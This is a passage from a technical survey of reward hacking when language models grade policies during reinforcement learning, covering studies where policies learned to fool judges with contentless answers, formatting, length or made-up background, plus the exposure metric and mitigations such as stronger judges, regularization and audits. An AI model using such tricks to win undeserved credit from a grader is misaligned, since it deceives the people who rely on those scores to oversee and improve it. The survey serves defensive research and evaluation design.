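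The choice of judge can still decide the result of a comparison. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, tested two models on questions that the supplied text only partly covered. A Claude Haiku judge found a slight difference in how often the models added unsupported claims. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge, it found many more such claims in both models' answers, and the difference disappeared. RAGAS, a standard grounding metric, flagged all 20 answers it was tried on, including five that the author considered clean, partly because it counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. Used as a reward, it would discourage a policy from admitting that the text doesn't contain the answer.

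### Length and empty answers

Judges also respond to features unrelated to truth, such as length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this with 50 pairs of answers, each made up of a short answer and a longer version that added no facts. Three judges preferred the longer version, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. They also chose a complete answer over a truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases, so they could recognize quality but still gave extra credit for length.

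Some judges accept answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and announced a solution without giving one, but the judge kept marking them correct.

The researchers then gave a range of judges ten answers with no content, either bare punctuation or stock phrases that introduce a solution, on five sets of questions. Most of the questions were mathematical. They also measured how well some judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, again using Cohen's kappa.

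| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as often as GPT-4o did, but accepted more than four times as many empty answers. A check on ordinary answers can't reveal this, because an untrained policy almost never gives an empty one. A larger judge isn't always safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models that graded ordinary answers well, the 7B and 14B models accepted fewer empty answers than the 32B and 72B models.

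The rates also vary by subject. On the set that included factual and commonsense questions, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted only 0.7% of the empty answers and GPT-4o 10.4%, but Qwen2.5-72B still accepted 51.4%.

### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied judges for mathematics. Rule-based checkers, which compare formulas and numbers, almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones. The researchers therefore had a language model recheck every answer the rules rejected. When this second judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general model, the trained policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% with rules alone.

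They then fine-tuned the second judge to grade more accurately. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But this judge did worse when used in training. After about 450 steps, the policy's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o, which graded samples as an independent check, found fewer and fewer correct answers. The policy had learned to write either a single symbol or long stretches of gibberish. Even the best version of the policy, from before the collapse, scored only 55.6%.

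Huang and colleagues next tested judges on 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. Fine-tuning had made the second judge easier to fool in some ways. It accepted 35.0% of answers that merely claimed to be authoritatively correct, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. But the original model also accepted more than 20% of answers of several kinds, and no policy had exploited it. The researchers suspected that their policies weren't strong enough to find its weaknesses.

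In the same tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% on average, far less than Zhao and colleagues had found. The difference probably comes from the prompt. Huang and colleagues didn't show general models the question, and when Zhao and colleagues left the question out, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on one mathematics set fell from 78.7% to 2.8%.

### A format that a judge mistook for correctness

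A policy that writes a single symbol is easy to catch, but *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a policy whose wrong answers looked better than before. It came from one of 16 GRPO runs comparing reward mixtures, four for each of four models. In this run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o graded the answers with the SimpleQA prompt, and an answer earned 1 for a "correct" verdict and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o also graded the policy on SimpleQA questions not used in training.

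The policy's SimpleQA score stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more, according to the training curve. The HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95% over the same period. None of the other 15 runs behaved this way.

Su's detailed analysis uses a separate snapshot from the end of training, with 150 SimpleQA questions. The judge marked 47 of the answers (31.3%) correct, far below the peak on the curve, and the post doesn't explain the difference. Su also checked whether each answer contained the reference or its main words. Only 6.7% of all the answers passed this check, and about 40 of the 47 that the judge accepted failed it. Before training, the judge accepted 5.3% of the answers, and 8.0% passed the check. On HotpotQA after training, the judge accepted 50.7%, but only 16.0% passed.

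The check that revealed the judge's errors is itself a crude form of word overlap, but its own errors are unlikely to explain a 25-point gap that appeared in no other run.

The judge's mistakes were systematic. Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times, and it accepted between 32.0% and 34.0% of the SimpleQA answers each time. It gave between 95% and 97% of answers the same verdict in all five rounds. A majority vote over repeated verdicts would therefore have made little difference.

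The policy's answers had become longer, with headings, bullet points and bold text. On HotpotQA, 59% of answers contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained a section of made-up background, compared with at most 13%.

To test whether the format caused the higher scores, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content, and then graded them again. A second test used a newer OpenAI model for the reformatting.

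| Policy | Test | Original answers | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on a mixture | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained on a mixture | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

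The ordinary policies gained between 7 and 17 points. The policy that had exploited the judge mostly lost a little, which Su takes as a sign that it had already found the format the judge scored highest. But GPT-4o's reformatting raised that policy's SimpleQA score by 10 points, which doesn't fit this explanation.

A larger weakness of the test is that GPT-4o, which itself scores about 38% on SimpleQA, may have replaced some wrong answers with the right ones while reformatting them. Larger gains from the newer model could come from these corrections or from a preference for its formatting. Checking whether the reformatted answers contained the reference would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the post reports no such check. The gap between 31.3% and 6.7% doesn't depend on this test.

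It was also a single run that nobody has repeated. The same model didn't exploit the judge when HotpotQA made up only 40% or 45% of its training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o as the judge, using the SimpleQA prompt, apparently without such trouble. With their method, which starts some sampled answers with another model's opening words, the SimpleQA score rose from 18.9% to 28.3%. The score on a test graded by Gemini 2.5 Flash also rose, from 16.1% to 18.6%, so at least some of the improvement holds under another judge. They still warn that a weaker judge may accept very long wrong answers, which would invite reward hacking.

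### Exposure

Why does a policy exploit some of a judge's errors and not others? Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that GRPO can reinforce an answer only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. They define the exposure of a pattern, such as an answer consisting of one symbol, as

exposure = N × p × FPR

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Suppose a step has 256 answers, 2% of them follow a pattern, and the judge accepts 60% of those. The exposure is then 256 × 0.02 × 0.60, or about 3 rewarded answers per step.

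| Pattern | Share of answers | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 20% | 2.0 |
| B | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| C | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |

In this example, the policy should exploit pattern B first, although A is more common and the judge accepts C more often.

The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. On 471 problems, they measured how often each judge accepted 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. The policy produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded an average of fewer than 0.03 such answers per step.

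The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by contentless ones. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in a third. The researchers then sampled 4,000 answers to measure how often the policy used each pattern, and recorded the results before reinforcement learning began.

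The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of wrong answers that followed it and that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest share of the policy's answers in 2.

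The false-positive rate is still a useful warning. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one in 97.4% of possible pairs, and the false-positive rate alone did so in 93.7%. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted the exploited pattern in only 37.9% of pairs, which is worse than chance and means that policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges.

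Exposure also explains a result that Huang and colleagues left unexplained. Their fine-tuned judge had false-positive rates of 63% and 61% on two of the patterns, compared with 13% and 37% for the original model. Policies that started from the same weights exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original judge in one. That was the only run with the original judge in which any pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92, the lowest level at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in the main runs.

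The timing also fits. The policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before it counted as exploited, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took. Rewards make a pattern more common, so they arrive faster as training goes on. This could also explain the long flat stretch and sudden rise in Su's training curve.

Replacing a quarter of the fine-tuning examples is drastic, so the researchers ran six more tests with just two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern would be exploited first, while either the false-positive rate or the policy's own habits predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps.

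In another four runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it correctly in any. When the blocked pattern was the one the policy had exploited first in the original run, the policy exploited another only 10 or 20 steps later.

Exposure predicts only which pattern appears first. In several runs, a second pattern with a higher false-positive rate later became more common than the first. Once the first pattern makes up most of a group, a new one spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the first.

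### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Half of the runs with the main judges used hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The other half used easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems. On easy ones, even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 didn't spread.

The judges weren't more lenient on hard problems, since they accepted 14.7% of the contentless answers on both sets. The difference comes from the advantage, which compares an answer with its group. With rewards of 1 and 0 and eight answers per group, a rewarded answer gets

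A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If a contentless answer is the only one accepted, its advantage is 2.47. If the judge also accepts five correct answers, the contentless one gets only 0.54. In the first ten steps, the easily fooled judges accepted about 21% of all answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, so a successful exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard set.

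Rejected attempts also affect training, so a pattern becomes more common on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. A pattern with a 60% false-positive rate is well above the 21% average acceptance rate on hard problems, so training on them reinforces it. On easy problems, the average is 64%, so training makes the pattern slightly less common. Lyu and colleagues note that their hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources, which could account for some of the gap.

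All of these results come from one small policy, one type of mathematics problem and patterns the researchers planted. In three control runs without planted patterns, they paired the hard problems with the judge that was easiest to fool and saw no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiments therefore show which error a policy exploits once it already produces several, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

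For factual answers, a judge's bias toward format or length may be more dangerous than its acceptance of empty answers, because policies already write long and formatted answers. In Su's other runs, up to 22% of the HotpotQA answers had headings. If 20% of the 256 answers in a step are formatted, and the format leads the judge to accept an extra 12% of them, the policy gets about six undeserved rewards in that step. The judge would need a very high false-positive rate on empty answers to give as many, because policies rarely produce them.

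Su's policy also faced hard questions. The judge accepted 24% of the untrained model's HotpotQA answers, close to the 21% on Lyu and colleagues' hard problems. When a policy can't answer a question correctly, a wrong answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward.

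## What makes a judge harder to exploit, and what it costs

A stronger judge makes fewer errors that the policy can exploit, but it costs more to run, and its verdicts are only as good as the standard it applies. Developers can also limit how far training moves the policy, balance several rewards, and check the judge's verdicts during training.

### A stronger judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Each medical or science question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met.

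Every 25 steps, a panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions in each field. The panel's scores never affected the reward. Because the panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, any gap between their scores comes from how they applied the rubrics.

The researchers then took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous check and counted those that all three panel members rejected.

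| Judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

In medicine, the weak judge agreed with the panel on five criteria out of six before training, but by the end of training most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. The shares of new credit that were undeserved are high from the start, probably because some credits are new only because the judge graded a borderline answer inconsistently, so an increase in the share is better evidence of exploitation than its level. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a strong judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it, but ordinary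 grading errors could also explain the flat shares for GPT-OSS-120B.

On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36% of errors), implied something without stating it (35%), or covered the right topic but not the specific claim (29%). GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting a criterion that asks for two things into two criteria should prevent some of the partial-credit errors with either judge, though the researchers didn't test this.

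### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't.

| Quality | Change after training |
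|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only about 9% was on being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and omission criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones.

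The panel preferred the shorter answers even though language models usually favor longer ones. But the panel members are still models, and each setting had only one training run. The link to the rubrics' weights is only a correlation, because nobody retrained the policy with more weight on accuracy. In a comparison of all four runs, training with the strong judge did limit the fall in overall quality, to 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

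Rewards that combine rubric coverage with grounding address the same gap by directly penalizing unsupported statements. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead fixes faults in the rubrics before training.

### Changing the rubric at every step

A policy can also learn to exploit a fixed rubric. Many rubrics repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized", so one template can earn credit on every question. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The judge scored all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO could still compare them, and the method needed no extra judge calls.

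GPT-4o mini provided the reward. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded the policy's answers on separate benchmarks. The table shows Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
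| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. For a developer who stopped training at the peak, removing criteria would add only 0.3 points in medicine and 2.3 in science. Stopping at the peak therefore provides most of the benefit, but recognizing when the peak has passed requires a measure other than the reward.

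### Limiting how far the policy moves

The usual way to penalize drift from the starting model is to maximize the reward minus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's answers, where π is an answer's probability under the policy and π₀ is its probability under the starting model.

A KL penalty works best against exploits that the starting model rarely produces. If a pattern appears in 0.1% of the starting model's answers, a policy that always uses it has a divergence from the starting model of at least log 1,000, or 6.9. For a pattern that starts at 20%, the minimum is log 5, or 1.6. The penalty should therefore discourage empty answers more than the headings and bullet points that fooled the judge in Su's run.

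Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the KL penalty with gradient regularization. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. When the smaller model was trained without any limit, its scores from the judge rose sharply, while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. It had learned to get higher scores by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

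Their alternative, gradient regularization, maximizes

J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training away from policies whose reward would change sharply if the weights changed slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often have this property. An odd arrangement of brackets may fool a judge only in a particular form, whereas a correct answer stays correct when the wording changes a little.

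The table shows accuracy on the test problems, with either a rule-based checker or the judge providing the reward for correctness.

| Limit | 0.5B policy, rule | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, rule | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

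The KL penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing, but it lowered the smaller one's score by eight points when the reward came from a reliable rule, which helps explain why many developers leave it out. Gradient regularization did better than the penalty in every column and added little computation. On a harder set of problems, it lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while writing the answers took 7.4 seconds. Both policies still did better with the rule and no limit than with the weak judge and either limit.

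The theory behind gradient regularization assumes continuous outputs, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favor an exploit if the judge rewards that exploit consistently across small changes. A judge's general preference for long, formatted answers might be such a case, because it doesn't depend on exact wording. The researchers ran no experiments on factual questions.

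### Balancing several rewards

A developer who wants accurate and readable answers may add a reward for each. GRPO then pays most attention to the reward that varies more within a group. If the rewards are uncorrelated, *MO-GRPO* shows that the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

σᵢ/σ

where σᵢ is that reward's standard deviation and σ is the standard deviation of the sum. Suppose factual precision has a standard deviation of 0.05 and a score for style has one of 0.25. The correlation with the advantage is then 0.20 for precision and 0.98 for style, so the policy learns almost entirely from style, even though the developer gave both rewards the same weight.

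The remedy is to normalize each reward before adding them:

Aⱼ = Σᵢ (rᵢⱼ − mean(rᵢ)) / std(rᵢ)

where rᵢⱼ is reward i for answer j. In the example, both correlations become 0.71.

The experiment on translating into Chinese used two rewards, BLEURT for similarity and TRank for readability. Before training, 14.7% of the Llama model's outputs weren't in Chinese. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 68.7%, while normalizing each reward lowered it to 5.6%. GPT-4o mini chose the GRPO-trained model's translations over the untrained model's only 33.2% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the model trained with normalized rewards. Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation didn't help (70.7% of outputs weren't in Chinese), because the more variable reward still dominated the sum.

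A simple rule worked nearly as well. With a large penalty for text that a language detector didn't recognize as Chinese, ordinary GRPO produced only 1.2% non-Chinese text and had a win rate of 71.5%. A developer who knows the exploit may need only a rule, but normalization can help against exploits that nobody foresaw.

Normalization gives every reward similar influence, even an unreliable one, so a style judge that the policy can easily fool counts as much as the fact checker. Like ordinary GRPO, it can also magnify trivial differences within a group. Using a fixed scale from earlier data avoids this, but it did slightly worse in one test, and the right scale differs between datasets. *GDPO* (2026) also normalizes each reward separately, then normalizes the sum across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the updates.

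### A second judge during training

Both rubric studies show that a second judge from another model family can reveal a decline that doesn't appear in the training judge's scores. In Yang and colleagues' medical run with the full rubric, GPT-4o mini's score rose to 72%, while Claude's peaked around step 240 and then fell. A constant difference in strictness can't explain scores moving in opposite directions, but judge errors that change with the policy's style could.

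Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, so Yang and colleagues could afford it only for periodic checks. If the training judge grades 512 answers per step, as in Wan and colleagues' runs, having Sonnet grade 100 answers every 20 steps adds about 20% to the grading cost. A hundred answers are enough to detect a 25-point gap, like the one Su found, but not a gradual three-point fall.

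The second judge may also share some of the first one's weaknesses. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that tricks a policy learned against one judge partly worked on others, though less well on stronger judges.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested a check that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the program measures how much less likely those answers are without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric, and stops shrinking when learning stalls. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The method requires a rubric, and it shows when to stop training but not what went wrong.

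### Cheaper alarms

A string match against the reference takes almost no compute. Lyu and colleagues ran a rule-based answer checker beside the judge but kept it out of the reward, so training did not push the policy to satisfy it. The checker agreed with a blind manual check on 195 of 200 answers, which were whole numbers and therefore easy to match.

Factual answers vary more in wording, so a developer should watch for changes in the gap between the judge's verdicts and the string match's. In Su's run, the two accepted similar shares of the SimpleQA answers before training, but the judge accepted far more afterwards. An alarm based on this change would have caught the exploit, but Su ran the check after training, and the method hasn't been tested live on factual questions.

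*AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents, puts word overlap back into the score by capping the judge's score at 0.2 if an answer shares no words with the retrieved documents. This blocks only the crudest fabrications, since a single shared word avoids the cap. Its developers intend the judge mainly for evaluation, because calling a hosted model for every training answer adds a long delay for little gain.

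For long answers, the number of supported claims and the refusal rate should be reported alongside the reward, because either can reveal a policy that scores well by saying less. OpenAI reported such claim counts for GPT-5, its 2025 model, on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 7.2 |
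| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, standard version | 9.6% | 5.9 |

The reasoning version cut the share of incorrect claims by about two thirds compared with o3 and lost only half a correct claim per answer. The standard version made a smaller improvement over GPT-4o and lost nearly one correct claim per answer. By a rough calculation from these averages, it dropped more than two correct claims for every incorrect one, which the error rate alone would not show.

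A refusal is sometimes the right answer, so refusals need some interpretation. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a separate evaluation-only judge that counts a refusal as exploitation if the reference contains a normal answer.

### People and agents as auditors

Human audits are the most direct check, but a small one can mislead. The developers in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adjusted a judge's prompt until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 sets of files. With the same prompt, agreement was only 51.9% on the full collection of 54. An audit should therefore use answers that weren't used to write the judge's prompt. It should also include recent answers that the judge accepted, because a sample from before training won't contain exploits that the policy learned later. Before training, a developer can audit patterns in order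 of exposure, the measure that Lyu and colleagues used to predict the first exploit.

An AI agent can search far more answers for signs of exploitation than a person can. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in the judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and asked an agent to find when the policy began to exploit it. The agent was given the prompts, answers, rubrics and scores, but was not told what the bias was. By comparing early answers with later ones, it found the start of exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Each run had only one planted bias, which is probably easier to find than several natural ones at once.

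When a policy writes out its reasoning, an auditor can also look there for signs that it is taking the judge into account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. The card also cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### Choosing a reward

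The checks matter most for judges, whose errors are harder to predict than a formula's. A judge's cost depends largely on how much of the answer it examines.

| Reward | Cost per answer | What it misses | Known exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Almost nothing | Correct answers in other words | Guessing when unsure, if a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know" |
| Token F1 | Almost nothing | Word order, and which words matter | Listing several candidates, seen in training with a similar F1 reward |
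| BLEU or ROUGE | Almost nothing | Truth, and good answers unlike the reference | With ROUGE, broken sentences that reuse the reference's words, or summaries that run to the length limit |
| Judge with a reference | One model call | Errors in details that the reference doesn't mention, and errors in the reference itself | Empty answers, and headings with made-up background |
| Judge that checks claims | Several model calls, often with web searches | Omissions and irrelevance, unless the reward measures them separately | Very short answers, refusals and filler claims |
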